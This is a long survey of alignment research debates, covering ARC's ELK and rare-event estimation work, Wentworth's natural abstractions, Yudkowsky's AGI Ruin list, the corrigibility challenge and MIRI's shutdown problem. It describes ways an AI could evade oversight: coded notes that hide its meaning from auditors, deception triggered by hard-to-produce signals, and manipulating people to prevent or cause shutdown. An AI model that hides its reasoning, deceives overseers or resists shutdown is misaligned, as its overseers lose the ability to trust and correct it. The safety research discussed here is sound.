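Wentworth first thought Christiano was ignoring all evidence that nobody could yet formalize. He compared this to saying we have no idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large trial is complete. Christiano replied that a difficulty is "concrete" if people can give several examples of it, show how each example defeats a particular approach, and say at which step of a plan it will appear. It doesn't have to be formalized, but people should be ready to change their minds if it doesn't appear where they said it would. Stories about a deceptive AI meet this standard without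 any mathematics, as do stories about judges too easily fooled to referee a debate between AIs.

Christiano also complained that he couldn't check Soares's reasoning, because it happened in private and outsiders saw only the resulting intuitions. He had spent a long time around MIRI and suspected that he understood its position better than almost anyone outside, yet he still couldn't tell whether Soares had a good argument. He allowed that Soares could reasonably find ARC's hopes for ELK just as vague. Soares made a similar complaint in his exchange with Stuart Armstrong about concept extrapolation. He wrote that it is easy to say a method should generalize, and asked for one example of current work on image classifiers that would help with the sharp left turn.

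### Wentworth's case for following the intuition

Wentworth objected that Christiano's method assumes that finding a faithful description of the problem is not the hard part. If it is, someone who works only on failures they can describe will never reach the hard part. He expected work on the clear parts to help somewhat with the unclear ones, but so slowly that it might never solve them.

Wentworth also thought researchers get useful evidence before they can define the problem, because people who study enough alignment plans keep running into obstacles that feel alike. He wanted them to compare those obstacles and look for one description that covers them all. He thought studying one failure of one plan usually produces a description too narrow to help with any other plan. Meanwhile, they could mostly ignore plans that don't address the common obstacle, and check one occasionally.

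Christiano accepted more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. He thought an intuition about a deep problem was a good reason to work on its simplest instances, as a physicist confused about a theory studies the simplest phenomenon that doesn't make sense. But he denied that alignment researchers had already seen the sharp left turn recur in this way. That is partly a factual question about past proposals. The two could have tested it by listing failed plans and asking other researchers to sort them by cause, but neither did.

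### Security mindset

Wentworth also objected that searching for describable failures will produce plans that ignore the failures nobody has thought of. He called this the opposite of security mindset, a term from computer security. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay distinguished security mindset from ordinary paranoia. A paranoid designer keeps working until they can't think of any attack that would succeed. A designer with security mindset also wants an argument that the system won't fail, built from specific premises that are each very likely to be true, because there may be attacks they failed to imagine.

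Christiano answered Wentworth with an invented dialogue. In it, a cryptographer notices that supposedly secure messages are open to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts the messages and poses as each side to the other. The cryptographer starts improving how people exchange keys. A skeptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that anyone with a true security mindset would worry about unknown risks instead of this known one. Christiano admitted the dialogue was unfair to Wentworth's view. He thought that people good at security spend most of their time on particular risks, and that if several risks share a deeper pattern, it should be possible to point to the pattern in any one of them.

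This is good advice about how to spend a working day. But attackers keep breaking real cryptographic systems, and the field survives to learn which assumptions were wrong. Alignment researchers may not have that advantage. Another commenter added a third character to the dialogue, an engineer building a quantum computer for an intelligence agency. The cryptographer might block every attack possible on an ordinary computer and still lose to this engineer, because the cryptographer's assumptions about what attackers can do were wrong.

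In 2021, someone asked Christiano why he wasn't more pessimistic about alignment, given that security proofs in cryptography have often failed to rule out attacks on real systems. He expected that theorists could usually have described those attacks beforehand, and that people hadn't cared enough to deal with them. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases in which an analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

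Christiano did not expect to prove that an AI is safe. He hoped at best for convincing arguments, some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, and then extensive experimental work. That falls short of security mindset as the commenter defined it, although Christiano described the stronger standard as a further stage of the same process. Wentworth's objection therefore matters less when researchers choose what to study first than when they decide whether to run a dangerous AI, because one overlooked failure could then be fatal.

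### Ngo's attempt to reconcile them

Richard Ngo suggested that the two camps were asking for different kinds of concreteness. Christiano wanted concrete problems and found Yudkowsky's and Soares's vague, while Yudkowsky and Soares wanted concrete solutions and found everyone else's vague.

Christiano found this pattern interesting but didn't think it fit the case. ARC was writing down actual algorithms meant to solve ELK, and he spent much of his time looking for the best arguments that they would fail. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were vague about both problems and solutions. He expected them to reply that he was precise only about the parts that don't matter, and that he pushed all the difficulty into the parts he left vague.

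Wentworth agreed that people might divide in the way Ngo described, but denied that the two methods carried matching risks. Ngo had warned that someone following Wentworth's method could spend forever trying to pin down a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth replied that a nonexistent problem would usually produce no pattern, and that if people saw one anyway, they would have plenty of chances to discover the mistake while trying to formalize it. He argued that his method was simply better because it used all of Christiano's evidence and the intuitions as well.

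Extra evidence helps only if people know how much to trust it. Wentworth himself called human pattern-matching notoriously unreliable, yet researchers using his method rely on it to choose which plans to ignore. They could pursue a false pattern for years before an attempt to formalize it failed clearly enough to make them stop. Ngo ended up closer to Christiano's view. He thought people get lost in abstractions very easily and should look for examples much more often, even when they are confident they aren't lost, because examples also help others follow their reasoning.

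### A reporter that falls behind

ARC's reporter, the part of an AI trained to output the information the rest of the AI has learned, is an example of how the two methods differ in practice. Suppose the reporter's answers are accurate when training ends. Would they stay accurate if the AI then gained new abilities without further training?

A commenter on Soares's post offered a story of the kind Christiano wanted, without claiming that it was especially likely. Developers freeze a language model and the system that audits it, so neither can learn through training. The model can still write notes, test its ideas, record the results and read everything again later. It might even write the notes in its own code to hide their meaning from its overseers. It uses the notes to write better prompts for itself, and the model and its notes together become so much more capable than the model was alone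 that the frozen auditor can no longer keep up.

Christiano's method would start by filling in the details. In one version, the notes let the model carry out much longer chains of deduction than it did in training, and its conclusions remain true because each step is valid. A reporter that learned to track those steps might remain accurate too, but if it learned instead to give whatever answer a person reading the notes would believe, it would fail as soon as the model wrote in code. Both kinds of reporter could have earned the same score in training, so Christiano would probably spend the month looking for a training method that favors the one that tracks the steps.

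He would count the method as a failure if he could tell a plausible story in which its reporter gives false answers. If he could find no such story, he would add detail to the method until one appeared or the method was ready to try. He would also postpone some stories, such as one in which habits of thought might spread inside an AI because they gain influence, even if the AI never chose them. He thought a large enough ARC should already be studying this, but gave it low priority because it was so remote from existing systems.

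Wentworth's method would start by comparing this failure with others. The reporter loses track of a concept when the model moves it into coded notes. The diamond-making AI in Soares's example may lose track of diamond when its theory of physics changes. In both cases, people attached something important to a concept inside the AI, which the AI then began to represent differently. Wentworth would spend the month looking for conditions under which a concept has to survive such a change. He would want to test them on many existing systems and prove that they also hold for new kinds of system.

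The month's work would fail if the two cases had nothing important in common, or if the conditions fitted only one of them. Even if a reporter worked in every story about notes, Wentworth would not be satisfied unless someone could also explain why it worked. Christiano would probably find out sooner that a hunch was wrong, while Wentworth would be better prepared for an ability that develops in a way nobody had listed.

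### What ARC has produced

In 2022 ARC hoped to solve ELK with heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate without a proof. A typical one treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as estimating how often an AI would do something catastrophic, and doing so more efficiently than by running the AI on random inputs.

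Suppose a program flags an AI's output as catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of a catastrophe is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, and estimating it directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random trials. Someone who understands the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million trials.

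ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. It may use the network's weights and an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure without relying on untested inputs resembling tested ones. For example, suppose a rough argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. If there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2<sup>n</sup>, which is almost 0 when n is large, until it is given an explanation of the pattern. Not generalizing from tested inputs is useful against an AI that behaves well only when someone is testing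 it.

ARC reached its statement of the principle in much the way Christiano recommends. In the first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. There might also be a good explanation that no one could find, so ARC added a version in which a second process builds the explanation while the network trains. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its researchers rely on their shared judgment of what counts.

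ARC has made the most progress on networks that have learned nothing:

| Problem | ARC's progress |
| --- | --- |
| Chance that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions | An algorithm that competes with sampling (2025) |
| Wide networks with random weights | Substantially more efficient than sampling, in theory and in experiments (2026) |
| Very wide two-layer networks with only the second layer trained | Substantial progress but no full solution (2025) |
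| A trained network with 432 parameters | No estimate that matches sampling (January 2026) |

For random networks, the algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs. It then works layer by layer to the output, calculating the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer's values from those of the layer before. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this is more efficient than sampling and suggests that, with further work, training networks against rare failures could take much less compute. The mathematical result is real, but a random network has no knowledge for a reporter to reveal.

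ARC had previously worked on language models. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described methods that used a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs and beat ordinary sampling. The team then moved to simpler random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which launched a public contest in 2026, explains ARC's hope that good methods for random networks will lead to good methods for trained ones.

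ARC still has a lot left to do. In January 2026, its *AlgZoo* presented a collection of tiny trained networks and said that matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including the one with 432 parameters, would be "a major research breakthrough". Later that year, Christiano wrote in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. A commenter replied with exact accuracy figures for several of the AlgZoo networks, calculated from their weights, but kept the code private and didn't compare the computation required with what sampling requires.

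ARC's first bet is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume about regularities in their own fields. Christiano thinks this is very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimated that ARC's work over the following few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He considered that reduction exceptional for one small organization.

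ARC has made much less progress on the question that originally motivated ELK, which is how to distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because an AI hacked the cameras. ARC still wants to answer it, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. It also calls ARC's ideas about identifying the structure of trained networks half-baked. ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the paper says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

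Wentworth had warned of this outcome. After four years of work on problems it could describe, ARC has good theorems and a much clearer research program, but it still cannot state the part closest to its original question. But the same researcher credits the matching sampling principle with a run of technical progress that also clarified the larger picture, which is how Christiano expected concrete problems to help.

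Christiano described the remaining gap in similar terms. A successful estimator would never report that an AI is trying to take over. But its estimate of how likely an investigation was to find something horribly wrong would jump when the attempt began. This method fails if the AI can also fool the investigators. ARC could instead ask what people would find if they shut down every AI before investigating, but he thought answering that would require solving the core difficulties of alignment.

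ARC has a partial answer to the problem of a reporter that falls behind. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. A finished network could in principle be just as unreadable, so ARC plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. For the model with the notes, ARC would also have to track what the model writes after training ends.

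### What natural abstractions has produced

By 2025 Wentworth had proved a narrower version of his natural abstractions hypothesis with David Lorell. Their result gives conditions under which a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in another.

For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias many times and divides the results into two large batches. Either batch is enough to work out the bias almost exactly, and anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

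Now take a second mind that makes the same predictions about the flips but uses different internal variables. Suppose the two batches are also independent once those variables are known. The bias can be read off either batch, so the two readings are independent given those variables as well. But the readings always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the second mind's variables must determine the bias. This argument assumes that each batch reveals the bias exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell proved that an approximate version holds when there are small errors.

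The result partly meets the standard Wentworth set in 2022, since it covers new kinds of minds. It also states his intuition about a common bottleneck precisely enough to criticize, which Christiano had asked for. It does not show that diamond, honesty or human values meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions. That assumption could fail in the case Soares worries about, because an AI whose abilities had just grown enormously would predict many things better than people do.

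Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the second mind's variables determine the concept. Working out the concept from those variables could still take an impractical amount of computation, as with the scrambled programs that worry ARC, and a reporter would need an efficient way to do it.

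## Whether only a few people can find the problems unprompted

Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about how researchers should look for difficulties that nobody has stated yet, but Yudkowsky doubted that most researchers could find them at all. In point 39 of *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he had trouble hoping for real alignment work from people who had waited for someone else to persuade them. He did not know how to explain or teach the ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted. He guessed that it was related to security mindset, refusing to follow a script, and being able to work in a chaotic field.

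In point 41, Yudkowsky argued that a core researcher must be able to write the list without prompting, not just read it and agree. He was sure that his analysis contained mistakes, and he thought that finding them would take the same ability. As far as he knew, nobody else had written such a list, although he had left the job undone for about five years. He hoped that somebody might have known all of it but been unable to write it comprehensibly, though he did not expect this to be true.

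A researcher may also not write out the dangers because colleagues already know about them, or because the researcher is busy trying to fix one. A commenter questioned why finding the problem independently should matter so much. Nobody thinks climate researchers must have discovered climate change independently to make progress, and the commenter couldn't think of any field with such a requirement. Yudkowsky has a partial answer, which is that climate researchers can measure the temperature, whereas alignment researchers may have to foresee a failure that nobody would survive. That makes foresight unusually valuable, but a research group can use it even if only some members have it.

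### Hubinger's answer

Yudkowsky described the top-rated comment under his list, evidently Evan Hubinger's, as claiming that many other people could have written a similar list. Hubinger's claim was narrower. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. He thought it "ridiculously unfair" to blame others for not having written the list itself. He argued that no two overviews will match, since each writer has to choose what to include, and that several of Yudkowsky's points only answer particular bad plans.

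He went through the 36 technical points and named an earlier text for nearly all of them. Then he picked three at random and compared the wording:

- Point 14 concerns dangers that first appear when an AI could actually overthrow its programmers. Hubinger quoted a paper he had co-written, in which a deceptive model looks for good opportunities to turn against them.
- Point 15 warns that fast gains in ability may break many safeguards at once. Hubinger quoted Ngo on how quickly AI might pass human level.
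- Point 32 argues that an AI can't imitate human writing well without powerful reasoning of its own. Hubinger quoted himself on whether imitation would be enough to make an AI useful.

A commenter who sympathized with Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first two matches but thought the third was about a different subject. That seems right. Two good matches out of three are decent support for the claim that most of the list had already been published, but not for the claim that all of it had.

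Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new items for the list. Hubinger's best-known paper would not count, because it developed an existing idea. Hardly anyone could pass this test in 2022, since almost everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky or people he had influenced. Yudkowsky had prompts of his own. He said in the list that he had figured everything out from "the null string", meaning from no input, but in the discussion he agreed that several older writers on future technology, among them Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge, could count as having told him the subject was important.

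Yudkowsky then invited Hubinger to name difficulties the list had left out, with "bonus points" for any that Yudkowsky hadn't invented. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One was about adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the misbehavior away. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that is easy to recognize but hard to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. The testers would never find that signal, so they couldn't rule out deception this way.

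Another problem was that a model might influence its own training so that its deception ends up encrypted in the finished network. Even with perfect tools for reading the network, researchers would then miss the deception unless they had also watched the training, as ARC now hopes to do. Hubinger also cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether it has a given kind of behavior. He added that researchers might still be able to check for some internal feature that guarantees good behavior. A further difficulty arises when a model searches for other programs, because these need not be simple or fast even if developers selected the model for being so.

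Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn the answer into a full post and to keep going for as long as he could. His only stated reservation was that he had been trying to list more central difficulties than the ones Hubinger gave. Nobody came closer to passing the test in point 41 than Hubinger did here. He had been asked for difficulties, but nobody had told him what they were.

Some readers who accepted most of the list also doubted this part. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took one of Yudkowsky's messages to be that nobody else seems able to understand the problems well enough to explain them, and that people who can't explain them can't do useful safety work. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but did not think anyone could be so confident that there were no other valuable people, even if there were fewer than the world needs. He also wanted someone else to write a second, better organized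 version of the list without the ranting.

### The difficulties in ARC's report

Christiano's last of 27 disagreements is about point 41. He saw Yudkowsky's list as mostly rhetoric and pedagogy, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize. He wrote that ARC's report on ELK, published half a year earlier, describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the technical ones in the list. About half of the ten overlap with the list.

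The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. Its reporter has to tell people whether the diamond is there, even when a thief has tampered with the cameras. Three of the difficulties in the report show roughly what Christiano meant.

The basic difficulty is that training can't separate an honest reporter from one that says what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the thief has fooled the people, who then can't supply the right answer. This difficulty overlaps with points 18 and 20 of Yudkowsky's list, where he warns that the reward an AI receives is not a reliable sign of a good outcome, and that human raters make errors an AI can learn to exploit. Hubinger had matched the same two points to the same report.

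Developers might try to favor the honest reporter by preferring simple ones, because an honest reporter doesn't have to imitate a human. But it does have to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, and that translation gets longer as the AI's picture of the world becomes more elaborate and alien. A description of how humans think stays about the same length. For a sufficiently advanced AI, the dishonest reporter may therefore be the simpler one, and developers who prefer simplicity would select it.

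Another idea is to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI work out what happened in the vault. True answers should be more useful for this than the beliefs of a deceived person. But the reporter could give the answers a deceived person would give and encode the useful information in its choice of words. The second AI would learn to decode it and do well at its task, while people would still read that the diamond is safe.

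The last two difficulties are narrower than most of Yudkowsky's points, since each defeats one training method. They are also easier to check, because a reader can follow the steps and try to repair the method. Whether they are as severe as his points depends on how promising those methods were. Christiano was also judging his own organization's report, as Yudkowsky was judging his own list. But ARC's researchers had found and clearly explained serious ways for alignment to fail, which point 41 implies almost nobody but Yudkowsky could do.

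### The corrigibility challenge

Some readers asked Yudkowsky why, if he wanted to show that nobody else could write a list like his, he had never challenged anyone to try. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), he answered that people don't like such tests and aren't persuaded by them. He added that he didn't really believe in them himself, because he would fail many tests that other people might build around things they find easy. He set one anyway on 19 June and said he might be pleasantly surprised.

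A commenter asked how this fitted with treating the absence of other lists as important evidence. It fits badly, because before June 2022 people did not know there was a test, so the lack of a list from them was weaker evidence than a bad list would have been.

The task came from an online novel that Yudkowsky was writing with a co-author, in which one author's installment is called a "tag". In the story, a civilization called dath ilan has plans for an AI that could carry out a single task without destroying the world. Yudkowsky had written 2,169 words in one afternoon on the principles the AI's designers would follow to keep it corrigible. He asked readers to write something better before he published his version, which he expected to do in a day or so.

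He wanted principles on the level of "myopia", which roughly means building an AI that cares only about the near future. He believed he had invented every such principle except myopia and Jessica Taylor's "quantilization", in which an AI picks at random from a range of good actions instead of looking for the best one. He counted "low impact" among his own inventions, but he also wrote that ideas on that level had always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve. If so, a long list of them would not prove much about the person who wrote it.

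Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, posted 15 principles that he had brainstormed in about 40 minutes:

| What the principles are for | Number | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countering the urge to gain resources and survive | 3 | Penalize the AI when its internal state reveals a lot about distant places, a sign that it is affecting them |
| Limiting how hard it thinks | 3 | Charge it a cost for computation that starts small and rises steeply |
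| Setting traps | 3 | Attach large penalties to disturbing certain unrelated objects, without telling the AI which ones |
| Overseeing its plans | 4 | Have other systems look for flaws in each plan before the AI acts |
| Making it understandable | 2 | Train a separate system to explain its reasoning in human terms |

One of the 15 principles would make the AI want to stop existing, and finishing its task would be the simplest way to do that. Someone objected that a powerful AI might destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI. Another reader preferred the comparison to a good teacher, who tries to become unnecessary but doesn't leave before the students are ready. The exchange illustrates Yudkowsky's remark about how easy it is to come up with ideas, because a principle that takes one line to write can need years of work before it is safe to use.

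Kulveit thought a capable writer with GPT-3's help could turn his list into a compelling text ten times as long in a few hours or days, but saw no reason to do it. He readily granted that Yudkowsky was better than anyone else at writing this kind of fiction about alignment, but objected to the suggestion that nobody else could come up with the principles.

Wentworth spent one and a half to three hours on his entry. He wanted a system that stops and reports an error at the first sign of trouble, stays within a small region of space and time, reasons in terms people can follow, and accepts correction while it runs. He also pointed out conflicts between these aims. For example, a system has to think about distant places to avoid affecting them, but it is also supposed to avoid thinking about them. He proposed choosing problems in which the conflict doesn't arise, and having the system report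 an error when it does. He expected such a system to do nothing useful at first, but thought its error messages would gradually make its designers less confused.

The shorter entries contained good ideas as well. One commenter thought the central problem was the difference between two preferences that sound alike. An AI might prefer to shut down once someone has pressed the button, or it might prefer that the sentence "if someone presses the button, I shut down" be true, which it can ensure by keeping everyone away from the button. Another commenter proposed checking each plan twice, the second time with random errors added to the AI's predictions of what people will do. A plan that fails the second check probably depends on manipulating someone. Other entrants called themselves amateurs, and one said they had never thought about corrigibility beyond glancing at one web page.

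Nobody announced a winner. Someone replied to Kulveit's entry that it was the best list so far. After Yudkowsky published his installment, a reader compared it with Kulveit's and Wentworth's entries and found no list clearly superior. The differences seemed to be mostly a matter of taste, not of one list missing a couple of items. The reader also thought Yudkowsky's principles were much less clearly fundamental than the points in *AGI Ruin*. Another commenter concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic. A later commenter, who had talked to Yudkowsky and better understood how he had arrived at the principles, now found them good and not arbitrary, though still largely a matter of taste.

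These readers gave only quick impressions, but if Yudkowsky had an ability that almost nobody else has, his list should have stood out more clearly from one written in 40 minutes.

### Christiano's account of corrigibility

Christiano predicted in his comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that the outcome would depend on taste, and said he saw Yudkowsky's claim about *AGI Ruin* in much the same way. He thought a list of principles was the wrong kind of answer because it describes what a corrigible system does, such as shutting down when asked, but not what makes it corrigible, which designers need to know.

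He explained his own view with a broken vase. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It has four options:

1. Tell the owner.
2. Clean up the pieces and say nothing.
3. Make a weak attempt to hide the accident, for example by putting some other object in the vase's place.
4. Buy a vase that looks the same and tell an elaborate set of lies to cover up the switch.

The owner prefers the first option to the second, and the second to the third. The owner would like the fourth least if they understood it, but they notice nothing wrong and rate it highest. So two very different kinds of behavior earn good ratings, with badly rated behavior between them. Christiano called behavior near the first option corrigible and behavior near the fourth incorrigible.

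He found the same pattern in other cases. An AI that has been told to switch off can avoid a bad rating by obeying or by overpowering the people who would give the rating, but it gets a bad rating if it tries to resist and fails. An AI whose thoughts people are inspecting can ignore the inspection or deceive the inspectors completely, but they catch it if it hides its thoughts clumsily. In each case people notice and correct a small loss of information or control, but a large enough loss leaves them unable to do either.

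If the pattern holds generally, corrigibility is less arbitrary than a list of principles makes it look, because people could draw the line in slightly different places and still separate the same two kinds of behavior. An AI could also learn the distinction fairly easily, since many different rules would sort the behaviors correctly. Almost all the difficulty would be in understanding the world and predicting what people would rate highly.

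One commenter doubted that the gap would persist in more realistic settings. The four options lie along a single line, but a real AI chooses among an enormous number of possible plans, and there may be a path from honesty to deception on which no step earns a bad rating. Someone who restated Christiano's picture in Yudkowsky's terms treated this as the main obstacle. Many methods can keep an AI on the right side of the gap in most directions, but one unguarded path is enough to defeat them. For instance, the AI might learn to distract its overseers a little at a time.

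Christiano had no proof that the gap exists. He didn't think anyone could yet describe the space of behaviors in a way that actually separates the two groups, and he said that if someone could, the problem would probably be nearly solved. He still thought people rate the two groups highly for different reasons, and that critics who want to show corrigibility is unworkable should address that difference directly. He argued that pointing out the countless ways to mislead people doesn't explain the difference away. He also thought researchers would usually do better to work on ELK, which has a clearer goal and probably similar core difficulties.

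To Christiano, corrigibility mainly means that an AI honestly reports what is going on. He suspected that Yudkowsky tied it more closely to the nature of agency, as MIRI had in its earlier attempts to formalize it, and that this was a mistake. If the two disagree about what the word means, entries written for one may not impress the other. Wentworth wrote in his entry that he didn't know what concept Yudkowsky had in mind, or whether it was coherent.

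### What the challenge could not measure

Yudkowsky asked people to do better than his installment "overall", but he named no judge, gave no criteria, and gave very little notice. One commenter remarked that the people able to do this tend to be busy, and Christiano, who commented at length, declined to write a list. The entrants were whoever read the post and had a free hour or two, so a poor set of entries would have shown little about the field's best researchers.

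The challenge also tested a different ability from the one in point 41. Yudkowsky told the entrants which problem to think about and what kind of answer he wanted, so they didn't have to notice anything unprompted. Good entries could show that other people can produce such principles, but not that anyone else would have seen the need for them.

A more formal contest, AI Alignment Awards, shows how the first set of problems could be avoided. It offered prizes for new contributions on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Of the 118 submissions, seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five received honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Judges commented on the winners. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralization, arguing that it mostly happens when a system in training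 fixes on something upstream of the intended goal and correlated with it.

Even in this contest, the organizers told people what to work on. A closer test of point 41 would give researchers an unfamiliar alignment proposal and ask them to list its flaws before reading anyone else's criticism. Graders could then compare these lists with Yudkowsky's without knowing who wrote each one. They would still need some way to decide which flaws matter most, and the two sides had already disagreed about that.

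### Whether the claim keeps people quiet

After Christiano published his disagreements, another researcher mentioned having privately written a similar list when *AGI Ruin* came out, and was glad the two largely agreed. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did it first. He said they should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

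Several readers told Yudkowsky that he was part of the reason they kept quiet. One wrote that when a respected leader publishes a long, angry post saying that other people's work is noise and that he is tired of criticizing their plans, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add to the noise or look stupid. This reader thought most people would decide to keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution. Another wrote that Yudkowsky had made it normal to talk down to people who ask questions. This reader would never post criticism on the site, because others had learned from his example and would respond the same way.

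Yudkowsky found this hard to reconcile with the private list, because someone who distrusts their own reasoning would not write down a series of disagreements with him. But the two attitudes are compatible, since a person can be fairly confident of an argument and still not want to defend it in public against a famous opponent. Yudkowsky also worried that people who kept such lists to themselves expected hostility from others as well.

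People also gave reasons other than fear for staying silent. One commenter suspected that most people do so for ordinary reasons, such as feeling that they are still learning and have little to add. Another researcher disagreed with *AGI Ruin* in several places but hadn't written this up because it didn't seem useful. A third commenter had become more optimistic after reading it, relieved that Yudkowsky had found no new kind of obstacle.

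Others defended the bluntness. One reader wanted Yudkowsky's opinion of a plan before anyone else's, because he was obviously not trying to look professional or impressive, which made it easier to see what he was judging. The reader also trusted him to recognize a good idea from someone unknown. Another reader, commenting on *AGI Ruin*, had made different life decisions because Yudkowsky had stopped being polite. Yudkowsky told a critic there that he had spent years being more polite and less personal, and that people had nodded along and carried on as before.

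A harsh reviewer whom everyone believes to be honest helps only people who are willing to submit their work. When people never submit anything, Yudkowsky can't tell whether they lack ideas or just don't want to be criticized. One commenter, drawing on a book about safety in organizations, suggested that leaders admit their own mistakes, schedule regular talks so that junior people don't have to take the initiative, and accept that some of the criticism they hear will be poor.

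The tone of *AGI Ruin* can't explain why nobody had published a similar list before it. Yudkowsky's earlier behavior might explain a little, since the readers who complained also cited things he had written that April, but most of the five years he mentioned came before then. Hubinger's explanation covers the whole period better. The researchers who could have written such a list had already published most of its ideas separately, in papers about the problems they were trying to solve.

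## MIRI's own research record as a reply to its charges

Part of Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is very hard comes from MIRI's own attempts at it, above all its failed search for a formula for a corrigible agent. In his eleventh disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that this experience can't support so much confidence. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he thought MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Its failure to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility" was therefore not much evidence that corrigibility is "unworkable". Christiano thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment is, that it might be very hard, and that humanity could fail even if it isn't.

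As a hypothetical example, suppose someone gives even odds that a formula for corrigibility exists. If a group like MIRI would find an existing formula 10% of the time, MIRI's failure should raise the chance that there is no formula from 50% to only about 53%. If MIRI would find it 70% of the time, the chance should rise to 77%. So MIRI's failure is strong evidence against a formula only if MIRI is good at this kind of research.

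Christiano gave no evidence for his low estimate of MIRI. The comparison with other fields is also slightly unfair, since a good biology laboratory would fail to solve most problems in number theory. But number theorists have methods that earlier generations tested. Nobody had such methods for corrigibility, and without them a first attempt can easily fail on a problem that later turns out to be ordinary.

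Christiano's thirteenth disagreement is that Yudkowsky often moves from "this doesn't solve the problem at once" to "research on this won't help". For example, Yudkowsky objects to using interpretability tools in training, but later researchers could use the tools in some other way. Anyone who predicts that a line of research will fail has to consider what its researchers might try, beginning with the strongest existing proposals, and Christiano said Yudkowsky had not done this. He also noticed that Yudkowsky readily expects a clever AI to find a way to cause trouble, but gives much less credit to people looking for a way to prevent it.

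Yudkowsky could partly defend this difference. An AI that finds one flaw in its safeguards can use it, but researchers who find one good method also have to know that it is good. This justifies caution before running a dangerous AI, but not expecting little from research.

### The shutdown problem

MIRI published its main attempt at corrigibility seven years before *AGI Ruin*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, among them Yudkowsky, studied a small model of an AI with an off switch. The AI acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. The programmers have one rule that scores normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into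 a single rule under which the AI:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent the press;
3. does not try to cause the press;
4. makes sure that any AI it builds also obeys shutdown commands;
5. otherwise does its normal work as well as it can.

The obvious solution is to score the AI on normal work if nobody presses the button and on shutdown if somebody does, but it is hard to decide how many points shutdown should be worth. Suppose the AI expects 10 points from normal work and a 50% chance of a press. It can reassure the programmers, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Doing either lowers its score for normal work by one point.

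| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it does neither | If it reassures them | If it alarms them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An AI that values shutdown too little manipulates people into leaving it on, and one that values it too much scares them into switching it off. An AI leaves the programmers alone only when it values being shut down and staying on about equally. That balance doesn't last, because the AI has more to lose from a shutdown after winning the lottery and less after a setback.

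Stuart Armstrong, another of the authors, had proposed a remedy called utility indifference. Whenever someone presses the button, a correction to the AI's score makes its expected score the same as if nobody had pressed it. The correction adds the score the AI could have expected from normal work and subtracts the score it could have expected from the shutdown rule. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with this correction shuts down when told to. It also won't give up any normal work just to make a press more or less likely.

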